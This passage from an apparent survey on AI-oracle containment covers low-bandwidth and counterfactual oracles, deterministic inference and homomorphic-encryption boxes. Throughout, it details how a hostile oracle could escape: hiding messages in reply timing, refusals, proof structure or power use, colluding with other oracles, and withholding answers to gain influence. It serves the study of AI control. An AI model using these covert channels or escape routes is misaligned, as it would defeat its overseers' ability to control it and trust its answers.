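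Measurements can't close the gap completely either. Kocher's paper on power analysis observes that tests can prove a system insecure, but evidence that it is secure is never conclusive. At a 2009 conference, for example, designers presented a new method of generating random delays to protect small embedded devices, along with a way to measure its security. Coron and Kizhvatov, in *Analysis and Improvement of the Random Delay Countermeasure of CHES 2009*, then showed that the method was less secure than its designers had claimed.

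Even a correct theorem about correct code can leave out the step where the leak occurs. *SoK* (Brumley, 2026), a survey of the models behind the term "constant time", found that different groups define the term differently, and that what the models protect repeatedly differs from what the written specifications assume. Brumley looked for weaknesses in that gap and found one in how two widely used encryption libraries, OpenSSL and BoringSSL, load a private key. This step is outside the cryptographic operation that the models cover.

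## Oracle designs that restrict the answer to a few bits

Padding and rate limits control when an answer arrives but don't limit its content. A 500-word answer stored as plain text takes about 24,000 bits. The oracle with six allowed durations would need almost three days to send that much through its timing. Several writers on AI confinement have therefore tried to shrink the answer, hoping that a message of a few bits is too short to do harm.

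### From a leakproof world to safe questions

In a 2009 talk and a 2010 essay, the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI systems design ever more intelligent successors, and Chalmers suggested letting it begin inside a simulated world from which nothing could escape. *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of the talk, gives four rules: create the AI in a simulated world, leave no "red pills" (ways out, as in the film *The Matrix*), allow no external input, and go slow. The rules ban input because an AI that has read about people can work out what would persuade them to release it.

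Chalmers concluded that a perfectly leakproof simulation is impossible, or at least pointless. People would build the simulation to learn from it, and whatever they observe is information that has left it. He still recommended putting early systems in simulated worlds, as this is safer than giving them physical bodies.

Yampolskiy accepted that an oracle must output something and tried to control how much. His protocol allows only "safe questions", which people could answer by themselves given enough time. For example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, thinks them equally likely to work, and would need three years to develop and test either one. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one candidate works, choosing at random takes four and a half years on average, so a perfect answer saves a year and a half. A wrong answer delays the cure by only three years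 compared with a correct one. The reply fits in one bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a panel of experts can review each question beforehand.

Few questions worth asking fit this description, because experts must consider both answers about equally likely and be able to find the right one without help. The protocol also does not stop a helpful AI from winning so much trust that its operators relax the rules themselves. Yampolskiy expected the protocol only to delay harm.

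### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke turned the short answer into a design with explicit conditions. They begin with a pessimistic assumption: some possible output would lead to the oracle's escape if people read it, and escape would bring the oracle more reward than an honest answer. An oracle free to write anything would then write that output. Their low-bandwidth oracle has no opportunity to do so if the following conditions hold:

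- The operators write a list *L* of allowed answers in advance, and the oracle must pick one of them.
- The list is short. If the shortest dangerous message is *K* bits long, *L* must have fewer than 2^*K* entries.
- The reward covers a single episode. The oracle answers one question, receives its reward by the end of the episode, and gains nothing from anything that happens later.
- Announcing the answer does not change which answer is best.

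Armstrong later looked for questions that suit such a design. In *Contest*, a post from 2019, Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to an oracle. One entry asks whether an earthquake above a certain magnitude will strike a certain area within a certain period. The only answers are "yes" and "no". After a "no", the operators shut the oracle down without any reward. After a "yes", they wait until the period ends, then give a reward of 1/*p* − 1 if the earthquake happened and −1 if it didn't. If the oracle puts the chance of an earthquake at *q*, its expected reward for "yes" is

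*q*(1/*p* − 1) − (1 − *q*) = *q*/*p* − 1,

which is positive only when *q* is greater than *p*. With *p* = 0.1, a correct alarm earns 9 points and a false one costs 1, so the oracle does best by saying "yes" whenever it considers an earthquake more than 10% likely. An announcement can't cause or prevent an earthquake, so the last condition holds as well.

It often fails for questions about people. In one of Armstrong's sample questions, the oracle predicts which of a thousand companies will gain most in value over a week, and the programmer then invests in that company. Armstrong specified that the programmer should invest discreetly. A large purchase could make the answer come true, as the traders' purchases did in Byrnes's example. Another entrant had the oracle rank a million possible experiments and kept the ranking secret while scientists ran three that a program had picked at random.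 Independent experts judged the results before anyone learned which of the three the oracle had ranked highest.

The single-episode condition matters because a short list limits each answer but not the total over many answers. An oracle that optimizes only for reward in the current episode has no incentive to send part of a message now and the rest next month. Training might not produce such an oracle, however. A commenter on *Contest* pointed out that gradient descent, the standard training method, does not distinguish between a system that wants reward in this episode and one that wants it across many. Another commenter objected to arguments about why an ideal reward-seeker would behave safely, and wanted reasons to think that training would select a safe system.

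The counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads, so it has no incentive to manipulate its readers, and its answers can be as long as an essay. Occasionally, at random, the operators erase an answer unread and score it against what then happens. If they erase a forecast of next month's Google share price, the oracle loses points according to the squared error. The low-bandwidth oracle is useful where people have to act on an answer before they can judge it, as when they must fund a project to find out how good it is.

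### Two oracles and a ten-bit answer

Armstrong and O'Rorke consider a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer, when the operators are confident only that 5-bit messages are safe. The operators could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle then chooses among 32 options, and their combined answers cover all 1,024 possibilities.

If the operators can check the first half by itself, they run the first oracle, reward it and terminate it before starting the second. If they can check only the complete answer, the two oracles can collude. Each supplies half of a dangerous ten-bit message, the operators combine the halves and read it, and both oracles gain more from the resulting escape than from answering honestly. The oracles may not need to communicate, because two similar programs given the same problem could each work out the same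 message.

Suppose a faulty part is in one of 32 cabinets, each holding 32 parts. The first oracle names a cabinet, and a technician confirms that the cabinet is malfunctioning before anyone asks the second oracle about the part. A ten-bit password can't be checked in stages like this, because a lock that rejects a wrong password doesn't show whether the first five bits were right. Armstrong and O'Rorke therefore recommend questions that can be split into small steps, each of which the operators can verify before going on to the next.

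Counterfactual oracles can combine across time in a similar way. One entrant proposed asking an oracle to predict the message that people would send back to themselves from a week in the future, then noticed a flaw. If a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message, and the oracle would predict it. A series of oracles with overlapping forecasts could relay such a message back from decades ahead. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, posted in June 2020, Armstrong awarded $150 for finding this flaw. One fix from the discussion is to stop using oracles for *N* days whenever an oracle with an *N*-day forecast has its answer erased.

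### Delivery times, refusals and crashes

Counting the entries in the list *L* gives the size of the message only if the reader learns nothing except which entry the oracle picked. Suppose an oracle may answer "yes" or "no" at any time within a minute, and the reader can tell in which second the answer arrives. There are then 2 × 60 = 120 possible messages, or 6.9 bits. This exceeds the 5-bit limit even though the list has only two entries, because the delivery time adds 5.9 bits.

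Refusals and crashes can also carry information. If the oracle can answer yes, answer no or refuse in any of the 60 seconds, it can send 180 different messages, or 7.5 bits. If a crash looks different from a refusal, the number rises to 240, or 7.9 bits. Releasing every reply at the end of the minute removes the choice of second but still leaves four messages (yes, no, refusal and crash), or 2 bits.

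To get down to one bit, the operators must count every failure as one of the listed answers. A simple circuit outside the oracle could wait for the full minute and then display "yes" if it had received a valid "yes" and "no" in every other case. The earthquake entry partly does this by treating a time-out as a "no". The reader can then no longer tell a genuine "no" from a breakdown. For a different question, the same entrant proposed an infinite penalty for timing out. However, a real penalty is finite and does not deter an oracle that expects to gain more by escaping.

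Sometimes people want the timing of the answer to convey information. One contest entry lets a counterfactual oracle choose both a message and the moment when people receive it. The entrant suggested using a single possible message as an alarm, for example to stop a research program just before it becomes dangerous or unproductive. The message itself then carries no information, but an alarm that can go off in any second of a year carries up to 24.9 bits. Rounding the time to the nearest week leaves 5.7 bits. Rounding it to the month leaves 3.6, which fits within a 5-bit limit, though the alarm may then come several weeks late.

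An AI can also send messages through channels other than its reply. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, mention that an AI could adjust its computation to shape a graph of its power use, and so communicate with the researchers or distant third parties. They call for research into how much information a confined AI can communicate while security stays at its maximum. Any such limit has to cover everything observers can measure about the oracle, such as its power use, as well as its answer.

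### A few bits can decide something large

A bit limit restricts how much choice the oracle has. A 5-bit answer picks one entry from a list of 32. If the operators picked at random, each entry would have a 1 in 32 chance. An oracle can raise that chance to certainty, so it multiplies the probability of the worst entry by at most 32. But the bit limit doesn't restrict how bad that entry can be. If one entry is disastrous and the other 31 are harmless, a random draw would pick the disastrous one about 3% of the time, and a hostile oracle would pick it every time.

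One entrant wanted to ask a low-bandwidth oracle whether to release another AI that people were already convinced was safe. The answer would be a single bit, but it could determine everything that happens afterward. A commenter replied, "Don't let it control you with a single bit." The commenter added that there is no obvious way to reward an oracle for correctly judging that another AI is friendly, so the operators would already have to trust the oracle.

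A badly chosen reward can favor a harmful entry even if the oracle has no hidden aims. Another entrant proposed that the oracle choose up to seven ingredients for a new material and receive a larger reward the more the property rights sold for at auction. A critic answered that something obviously very dangerous might sell for the highest price, because governments would bid to keep it out of one another's hands.

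The options on a harmless-looking list may differ in an important way. Wei Dai suggested asking an oracle which course of action on a list written by people would have the best consequences. A commenter imagined that one of the options would prevent a hostile AI from arising. If that AI would give the oracle its maximum reward, the oracle would recommend a different option to let that AI arise, and its advice would look reasonable.

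*K* therefore depends on what people will do with each answer, so the operators can't calculate it from message length alone. For every entry, they have to consider what would happen if a hostile oracle picked it. A committee can do that for 32 entries, but for a million it would have to rely on a general reason why none of them could be dangerous.

### Removing the choice among equally good answers

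Many useful answers, such as mathematical proofs, can't be chosen from a short list. They can still be safer than free text if the oracle has little choice about how to write them. When an entrant suggested that a valid proof in a formal language would contain no hidden messages, Armstrong replied that it is quite easy to hide one by adding lemmas and steps. The order of the lemmas alone can carry a message, since ten lemmas that don't depend on one another can appear in 3,628,800 orders, enough to encode 21.8 bits.

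A canonical form prevents this by allowing only one version of each answer. For example, if the oracle is asked which two prime numbers multiply to give a certain large number, only one pair is correct, and a rule that the smaller comes first fixes the order. An ordinary program can check the result, so the oracle can't hide anything in an accepted answer. It can still convey one bit by choosing whether to answer. The correct answer can also be harmful in itself. If the large number is part of someone's encryption key, anyone who has the two primes can break the encryption.

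Proofs have no such natural canonical form. The commenter Gurkenglas proposed accepting only the shortest proof and requiring the oracle to prove to a simple checking program that no shorter one exists. People would see the proof but never the argument that it is the shortest, since that argument could contain hidden messages. That argument could also be enormous, because it has to rule out every shorter candidate. Another commenter suggested ranking all theorems in a fixed order and always requiring the lowest-ranked path, but doubted that this rule could exclude every way of encoding information.

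Paul Christiano had described another way to force a unique proof in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). The operators ask a series of separate AIs, which the essay calls genies, questions with one-bit answers:

1. They ask whether there is a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on until a genie finds one.
2. They ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0 and, if not, whether one begins with 1.
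3. They extend the beginning one digit at a time in the same way until they have the whole proof.

The result is the shortest proof the genies could find, with ties broken by alphabetical order. The method needs about two questions per bit, or roughly 20 million for a proof of 10 million bits. Christiano notes that techniques from complexity theory reduce this to about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion. In that version the last genie delivers the entire proof at once, so the operators must guarantee that it can find only one message that will get through their filter.

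Both versions assume that each genie wants to find a solution and won't spoil its own result to harm people. Readers of the essay objected that similar genies might recognize the procedure and agree on a malicious answer. Armstrong and O'Rorke's colluding oracles raise the same problem, and the number of genies makes it worse here.

If many answers are acceptable, chance can choose among them instead of the oracle. Gurkenglas suggested starting from a default random process for writing answers and keeping only the acceptable ones. The oracle may favor some of these answers, but it must prove that it gives none more than *c* times its default probability. With *c* = 1, it has to answer at random, and its only choice is whether to answer at all. Each doubling of *c* makes the oracle's task easier and gives it one more bit of influence. If one acceptable answer in a million is dangerous, an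 oracle with *c* = 32 gives a dangerous answer at most 32 times in a million.

This guarantee is more useful than a bit count alone because it limits the probability of harm, but it holds only if dangerous answers are rare among the acceptable ones. Operators could also defeat it by raising *c* whenever the oracle failed to answer. As Gurkenglas pointed out, an oracle that cooperates across episodes could keep refusing to answer until the operators had given it enough influence to achieve its goals.

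Shuffling is an easier way to remove part of the oracle's choice. In the contest entry about a million experiments, which was submitted as a question for a low-bandwidth oracle, the program eventually reveals the ten experiments the oracle chose, in random order. The shuffle removes 21.8 bits, as it would for ten lemmas, but the choice of which ten still carries about 177 bits.

### The cost in useful answers

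Babcock and colleagues classify containment measures as light, medium or heavy, largely by how much inconvenience developers would accept. Light containment is simple and convenient, and includes firewalls and sandboxes, which restrict what a program can reach on its computer. It suits groups that don't yet have a human-level system and want to keep one from escaping before they realize they have built it. Medium containment costs more, but the total cost stays within the same order of magnitude. Examples are specialized hardware, extra real-time supervision, and preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs.

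Heavy containment consists of measures that people have strong theoretical reasons to believe no AI could get around. Babcock and colleagues' examples include putting the data center in a very inaccessible place and limiting an oracle to a small number of yes/no questions, with the answers securely shuffled before anyone sees them. They expect developers in a competitive race to reject heavy measures because using them would mean falling behind. They also worry about containment that is usable only up to a point, after which a researcher breaks something essential to security to get around a limitation. With a low-bandwidth oracle, the researcher might only have to add to the list of allowed questions.

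Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy had already judged in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) that restricting an AI to multiple-choice output would severely hamper its usefulness. Armstrong acknowledged in *Contest* that operators can no longer ask any question they like or hold long discussions to clarify terms, but maintained that such oracles can still do "a surprising amount of good work". For example, a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects could ask the oracle to name a team, pick another at random, fund both for a year, and reward the oracle if its team performed better.

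William_S and Wei Dai shared the $350 prize for the best low-bandwidth question. William_S proposed listing possible lines of criticism of a plan for building a safe AI and asking the oracle which one deserves attention. The researchers spend the same amount of time on that line and on a random one, and reward the oracle if its choice proves more useful. Wei Dai proposed asking where on Earth to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress or in preparation. The police search there and, if they find enough evidence, investigate further. The reward depends on how serious the crime turns out to be. In another entry, Wei Dai proposed asking for the location and type of the most serious bug in a program.

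The questions differ widely in how much choice they give the oracle. List sizes marked with an asterisk are illustrative assumptions, because the entries don't specify them.

| Question | Allowed answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which of my friends will surprise me most? | About 8 friends | 3 |
| Which criticism of this plan deserves attention? | 32 lines of thought* | 5 |
| Which company will gain most in value? | 1,000 companies | 10 |
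| Which safety project should we fund? | 1,000,000 projects | 20 |
| Where is the most serious bug? | 1,000,000 lines of code* × 4 types of bug | 22 |
| Where is the evidence of the most serious crime? | Every 100-meter square of land × 10 kinds of place* | 37 |

Only the first two questions would pass Armstrong and O'Rorke's 5-bit test. The question about friends is one of Armstrong's own examples of the format. He considered it low-risk partly because it would give the oracle only about three bits of influence. Most of the questions with greater practical value need longer lists, and two of them lead to actions that outsiders could observe. An accomplice who saw which of a million projects received money would learn 20 bits from the oracle.

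The contest therefore supports Armstrong's claim that multiple-choice answers can be valuable, but gives much less support to the idea that 5-bit answers can be. Its evidence consists of proposals that Armstrong judged on paper, without testing them on a working system. The plan-criticism question is the best argument for very short answers, because people write every entry and a bad choice mostly wastes their time.

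Checking the answers also takes a lot of work. In William_S's entry, researchers have to follow two lines of thought for every one that the oracle recommends. In a similar entry, the oracle picks the paragraph of a technical proposal most worth examining, and a team studies it for perhaps three months before rating its own progress. With 32 paragraphs to choose from, the team would receive 20 bits of advice a year. The entrant conceded that this rewards the oracle for apparent rather than actual insight, and Armstrong agreed that the problem will remain until someone can measure actual insight.

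## Arguments from deterministic and encrypted computation

An oracle that picks from a short list can still vary how long it runs and how much power it draws. Restricting the computation itself could prevent this. On an ideal computer, a deterministic program can't get any information about the machine it runs on, and a program that runs in encrypted form can't control the machine's timing or power draw. The dispute is about how close real computers come to this ideal and what must be given up to get there.

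### What a deterministic program can learn

David Dalrymple (davidad) argued for deterministic computation in *Side-channels: input versus output*, a December 2022 LessWrong forum post. A mathematical function has the same value wherever someone computes it, so if a computer calculates a deterministic function correctly, the result depends only on the inputs, not on the temperature of the room, the time of day or the people nearby.

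The argument applies in only one direction, because people outside can open the computer, attach electrodes to its memory or listen to it with a microphone, while the program has only its inputs.

The post sets two conditions. The sandbox must withhold clocks, networks, randomness and other sources of nondeterminism, and use error-correcting memory. The training data must also be just as likely to arise in a universe where octopus-like minds made of organosilicon had built the AI. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this second condition, but large collections of web text don't. A language model has therefore already learned a great deal about people, and it learns more from every question. Determinism can still keep it from learning things that aren't in its inputs, such as how busy the building is.

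Determinism rules out time limits measured in seconds. If the operators stop a program after 60 seconds and take its provisional answer, that answer depends on how fast the machine was running. The limit has to count steps instead. To fix the delivery time as well, the operators can release the answer at a set time, late enough for even a slow machine to have finished those steps.

### Rounding errors, improvised clocks and memory faults

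Computers store most numbers with a fixed number of digits and round after each addition. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 each time. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A commenter on Dalrymple's post pointed out that a program can therefore infer from rounding how its machine divides up a sum, for instance among eight processor cores. Enough such clues might let an AI guess the processor's design and where to attack it.

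Dalrymple replied that binary arithmetic and most of its conventions are natural choices that alien engineers might also make. The commenter answered that each convention still reveals a few bits of information. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) measured how language models' outputs diverge across hardware, software and numerical precision, so the leak is real. But the amount leaked is fixed, because the rounding rules are in effect part of the function and don't change with outside events.

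Another commenter worried that a program without a clock could improvise one to exploit Spectre, a family of processor flaws. Spectre lets a sandboxed program read memory that should be off limits, usually by timing its own operations. The program might build a clock from row-hammering, which means accessing memory repeatedly until a bit flips. If it inserted an instruction between accesses, the number of accesses needed to flip a bit would depend on how long the instruction ran. The commenter did not claim that this particular attack would work. Dalrymple was confident that a sandbox with no nondeterministic facilities would block such attacks, and cited blockchains as a precedent, since their programs must produce identical results on every participating machine.

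The same commenter found the argument a bit circular, because preventing all nondeterminism obviously prevents a program from exploiting it. The criticism is fair, but the argument still replaces an open-ended question about what a sophisticated program could exploit with an engineering question about how often the computer makes errors.

Dalrymple cited a US government study that found 0.2 to 20 random memory faults per billion device-hours in large computing clusters. Training GPT-3 took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours, which implies between 0.0002 and 0.06 faults in the whole run. However, the two figures may count different devices. If the fault rate is per memory chip and each GPU uses 40 chips, the upper end rises to 2.4 faults, and later training runs have been much larger. Dalrymple made a better argument that random faults carry no useful information about life on Earth. Faults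 that a program causes itself, as in row-hammering, are more worrying because they can depend on the state of the machine.

Another objection was that AI needs massively parallel hardware, which makes determinism hard to achieve. Dalrymple answered that engineers can fix the order in which processors combine their results, though some processors then have to wait for others. The post's author said that a lab that cared could do this on GPUs with "no noticeable performance penalty".

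### What determinism costs in language-model services

Language-model services have since provided a test of that claim. In most of them, the answer to a question can depend on how many other people are using the server. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The model always chose its most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so the replies should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

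Batching can make a model's answers depend on how busy the server is. A server processes several users' requests together, and its kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Because the sums are rounded, a different order can give a different result. This is an inward channel, because other customers' activity affects the computation. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

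Batch-invariant kernels always add numbers in the same order. For example, when a model attends to 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might divide them into four groups of 250 to keep four cores busy. A batch-invariant kernel uses groups of 256 however many cores are free, which gives three full groups and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical.

Fixing the order slows the model down. Thinking Machines Lab generated 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU. This took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to 34% in SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. Xin and colleagues later measured much larger slowdowns for the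 built-in deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a competing program, partly because some of their test servers were so overloaded that the queues kept growing. Their own system, Detent, keeps most of the fast kernels and fixes only the few values through which the batch affects which kernels are used.

| Measured by | Deterministic system | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Modified vLLM, improved version | 62% |
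| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang | 34% on average |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Built-in modes of SGLang and vLLM | 67% to 930% |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Detent | 4% to 17% |

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, describes batch-invariant kernels used throughout training and inference and reports minimal overhead. The developers wanted easier debugging and consistent behavior between training and use, not confinement. Dalrymple's claim about overhead was too optimistic for the systems of 2025, but it is now nearly right for inference.

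Configurations labelled "deterministic" do not always give identical results. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four gave identical results in every comparison. With Gemma3-4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category, for instance when the server split a prompt differently or reused saved work. They then built an engine, Vosti, with a machine-checked proof that, for a fixed model and setup, the model's raw output depends only on the prompt and the random seed. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it is slower than the ordinary engines, and the proof assumes that the GPU compiler is correct.

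### The same answer after different times

Qin and colleagues' definition of determinism covers only the output. A system can satisfy it even if a request waits for an hour or never finishes.

Suppose a program checks 1,000 files for a fault, one per millisecond, and stops when it finds one. The program is deterministic, and it answers "yes" whether the fault is in file 3 or file 900. But the answer arrives after 3 milliseconds in one case and 900 in the other, so an observer with a clock can tell which file is faulty. The delay can reveal up to 10 bits of information. If the program checks all 1,000 files before it answers, it takes the same number of steps every time, though whether those steps take equal time depends on the hardware.

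A language model contains a similar loop, because it generates tokens until one marks the end of the reply. Even a deterministic model can therefore signal through the length of its reply or of the reasoning before it.

### Christiano's encrypted box

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with data that it can't read. The computer adds and multiplies encrypted numbers, called ciphertexts, and whoever holds the secret key can decrypt the result. Craig Gentry had recently shown that this was possible when Paul Christiano proposed using it to confine an AI, in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010). For a problem whose answer a program can check, the procedure is as follows:

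1. The operators create a public key, which can only encrypt, and a secret key, which they keep away from the computer that will run the AI.
2. They encrypt the AI's code and data with the public key.
3. The computer runs the encrypted AI for a preset number of steps, which produces an encrypted answer.
4. The operators destroy the AI.
5. A simple checking program, called the arbiter, tests the answer while it is still encrypted. The operators decrypt only the verdict, which is one bit.
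6. If the answer passed, they decrypt it. If it failed, they never look at it.

The computer can't read the data, so it can't do anything that depends on them. When an ordinary program would choose between results *a* and *b* according to a condition *c*, which is 1 or 0, the encrypted version computes both and combines them as

*c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*b*.

A computer working on encrypted data can select *a* if a secret bit *c* is 1 and *b* if *c* is 0, but it must perform the same operations in both cases. To look up a value at a secret location, it has to process every location where the value might be. It can't detect whether a loop has finished its job, so it must run every loop up to a limit set in advance. Google's compiler for encrypted programs accepts only such data-independent computations, which came as "quite a shock" to a reader commenting on LWN's *Google's fully homomorphic encryption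 package* (2021).

The encrypted program therefore can't influence how long it runs or which parts of memory the computer accesses. One commenter on Christiano's post suggested that an AI could send Morse code by alternating pauses with long and short computations. Christiano replied that an encrypted program has no way to pause. It also can't row-hammer its memory, because it can't choose which rows the computer accesses or how often.

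Power draw is more complicated because it can vary with the ciphertexts. Christiano argues that this variation can't reveal anything about the AI. If it did, someone could use it to distinguish an encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program of the same size, which the encryption is supposed to make infeasible. Another commenter wondered whether the AI could try different messages until one had a ciphertext that formed a visible pattern. Christiano answered that the AI can't predict the ciphertexts, because the encryption uses random numbers that the AI never sees.

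In the building with the power meter, an encrypted predictor would keep the computers equally busy whether it forecast 900 or 1,000 kW. It would need no dummy load, because the encrypted computation already includes all the work an ordinary one would skip.

### Keys, codes and the decrypted answer

The guarantee fails if the secret key leaks. Any computer that uses the key can reveal it through its emissions, as Christiano acknowledged, so it needs ordinary protection against side channels. An operator with the key might also decrypt a rejected answer out of curiosity. *FHE can't save us* (2024) adds that whoever holds the key to a very powerful AI has dangerous power over everyone else. It suggests dividing the key so that decryption requires several institutions to agree.

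Some faster designs for encrypted computing would break an AI's containment. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes one that sends intermediate results back to the customer, who decrypts them, carries out the difficult steps and encrypts the results again. This is reasonable when the customer only wants to keep genetic data from the server. If the AI were hostile, the design would expose the key holder's computer to unencrypted data from the AI throughout the run.

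The encryption must also be sound. Gentry's scheme relies on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and nobody has proved that these problems are hard. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Simon Willison (2026), thinks this is a good time for AI to become skilled at breaking codes, because people will have more trust in the codes that survive. His exception is the case where AI undermines all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

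*Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* aims to avoid such assumptions. A later commenter on Christiano's post favored secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each hold a meaningless share of the data. This method can be much faster and needs no unproved assumptions, but secrecy fails if enough of the computers' owners combine their shares.

Even if all of this works, the guarantee doesn't cover the decrypted answer. As with any oracle, the AI can send a message through what it writes and through whether it submits a passing answer. Encryption lets the operators count the bits in that message accurately, provided they fix the answer's length and release time, but it doesn't make the answer safe to read.

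In Christiano's original example, which was far more ambitious than a checkable calculation, the AI would design a new AI that was provably friendly to people, and the arbiter would verify the proof. A commenter thought it very unlikely that people would learn to verify a hostile source's design for such an AI before they could build one themselves. Christiano later wrote that the cryptography was fine but that he no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

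### The price of encryption

Encrypted numbers take up far more space than ordinary ones. With the settings in *Cachemir* (2026), one ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers and can occupy about 29 megabytes, roughly 440 times as much as the same numbers in 16-bit form. Each multiplication uses up some of the ciphertext's capacity for further calculation, so the computer must regularly restore that capacity with a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping, as *AEGIS* (2026) explains. In the genomic study, the keys and other supporting data for a version without the customer's help required more than 80 GB of GPU memory before any work on linking the model's layers had begun.

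Researchers have nevertheless run whole language models this way. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) presents Themis, which passed a 128-token prompt through all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on a single Nvidia H100. An earlier system, THOR, took 1,652 seconds on the same task. Themis was 4.51 times as fast, so it took about six minutes. Without encryption, an H100 needs at least 5 milliseconds, the time to read the model's 16 GB of weights from memory. Encryption therefore slows the computation by a factor of up to about 70,000.

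Generating text takes even more computation. The operations that *MOAI* (2026) lists for one layer of the same model add up to 24 seconds of GPU time for a single token, or about 13 minutes for all 32 layers. Thinking Machines Lab's ordinary server averaged 0.26 milliseconds per token with a model of similar size. Based on these figures, which come from different hardware, encryption multiplies the GPU time per token by about 3 million.

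The preset limit on loops also increases the computation required. If the operators allow replies of up to 1,000 tokens, the computer has to generate all 1,000 every time, which would take nearly nine days at *MOAI*'s rate even if the reply were just "yes". Many newer models reduce computation by using only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion out of 30 billion. In an encrypted run, the model's selection is hidden from the computer, which would therefore have to use all the parameters.

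*FHE can't save us* estimates an overhead of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times and concludes that encrypted boxing is impractical for the foreseeable future. The recent measurements support that conclusion for large models, though one of the post's arguments is too pessimistic. In its formula, the required computation doubles with each additional sequential step, which would have made a 32-layer model infeasible. With bootstrapping, computation instead grows roughly in proportion to the number of operations. Even the post's highly optimistic scenario for specialized hardware leaves a slowdown of 10 to 100 times. Software such as *TurboFHE* (2026), which automatically divides encrypted inference among several GPUs, can reduce the running time but doesn't remove the extra computation.

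Part of the benefit is available without encryption. Engineers can give an ordinary program the same preset loops and make it compute both sides of every choice, so that it performs the same sequence of operations for every question. Most of the arithmetic in a standard language model already works this way. The program can still influence the chip's power use and radiation, which depend on the actual numbers being processed. Hiding these effects is the main benefit of the extra computation that encryption requires.

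## Experiments on constant-time and constant-resource execution

Since the late 1990s, cryptographers have protected keys by writing ordinary, unencrypted programs that perform the same operations whatever secrets they handle. Their experience shows which parts of a computation software can keep constant and which depend on the hardware.

### Constant-time programming

Constant-time execution is a response to Kocher's 1996 paper on timing attacks. Many cryptographic systems raise a number to a secret power, the key. A simple program goes through the key bit by bit, squaring a running total for every bit and also multiplying it when the bit is 1, so its running time depends on the key. Kocher timed a common program of this kind on a 120 MHz Pentium. Calculations averaged 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of less than 0.06% of the average. 250 timings were still enough to distinguish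 a right guess about the next piece of the key from a wrong one in 88.5% of trials.

Kocher thought the obvious defense, making every operation take the same time, would be difficult and probably slow.

The rules that programmers now follow appear in Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* and in Jones (2020), in *Writing Constant-Time Code*, a set of slides from the chip designer Arm:

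- No branch, meaning a choice of what to execute next, may depend on secret data.
- No memory address may depend on secret data.
- No instruction whose duration varies with its inputs may handle secret data. Division is a common example.

The usual illustration is a program that compares a submitted code with the correct one. The natural way to write it stops at the first difference:

```
for each position i:
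    if a[i] is not equal to b[i]:
        return "different"
return "same"
```

The constant-time version always runs to the end:

```
diff = 0
for each position i:
    diff = diff OR (a[i] XOR b[i])
return diff
```

XOR gives zero when two bytes are equal and a nonzero value when they differ. OR preserves every earlier 1, so the result is zero only if all the bytes match, and nothing in the loop depends on where a mismatch occurs. Intel's example is the password "oops". An attacker who knows the length and can time the first version finds the password one letter at a time, in at most 4 × 26 = 104 guesses. With the second version, the attacker has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities to try.

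Table lookups break the rule about addresses, because a processor fetches recently used memory faster. The cipher AES uses a 256-byte table that spans four blocks of the cache on most processors. A spying program that detects which block the cipher used reveals 2 bits about the secret. A constant-time program reads the whole table in the same order every time and keeps only the entry it needs.

The extra computation that constant-time execution requires depends on the design. According to Intel, the simple method of raising a number to a secret power needs an average of 1.5 multiplications per bit of the key, while a straightforward constant-time version always needs 3. A better constant-time version handles several bits at once. With four bits at a time, it needs four squarings and one multiplication for every four bits, or 1.25 per bit, after preparing a table of 16 values. This is fewer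 than the leaky simple method needs, but the program must scan the whole table at each step.

Pornin (2025) points out in *Constant-Time Code* that "constant time" is a slightly misleading name. The running time may vary as long as it reveals nothing secret, so a longer message may take longer to encrypt. This suits cryptography, where the key is secret and the message length usually isn't. An oracle's operators need a stricter property, because they want the running time to be independent of everything the oracle computes, including the length of its answer.

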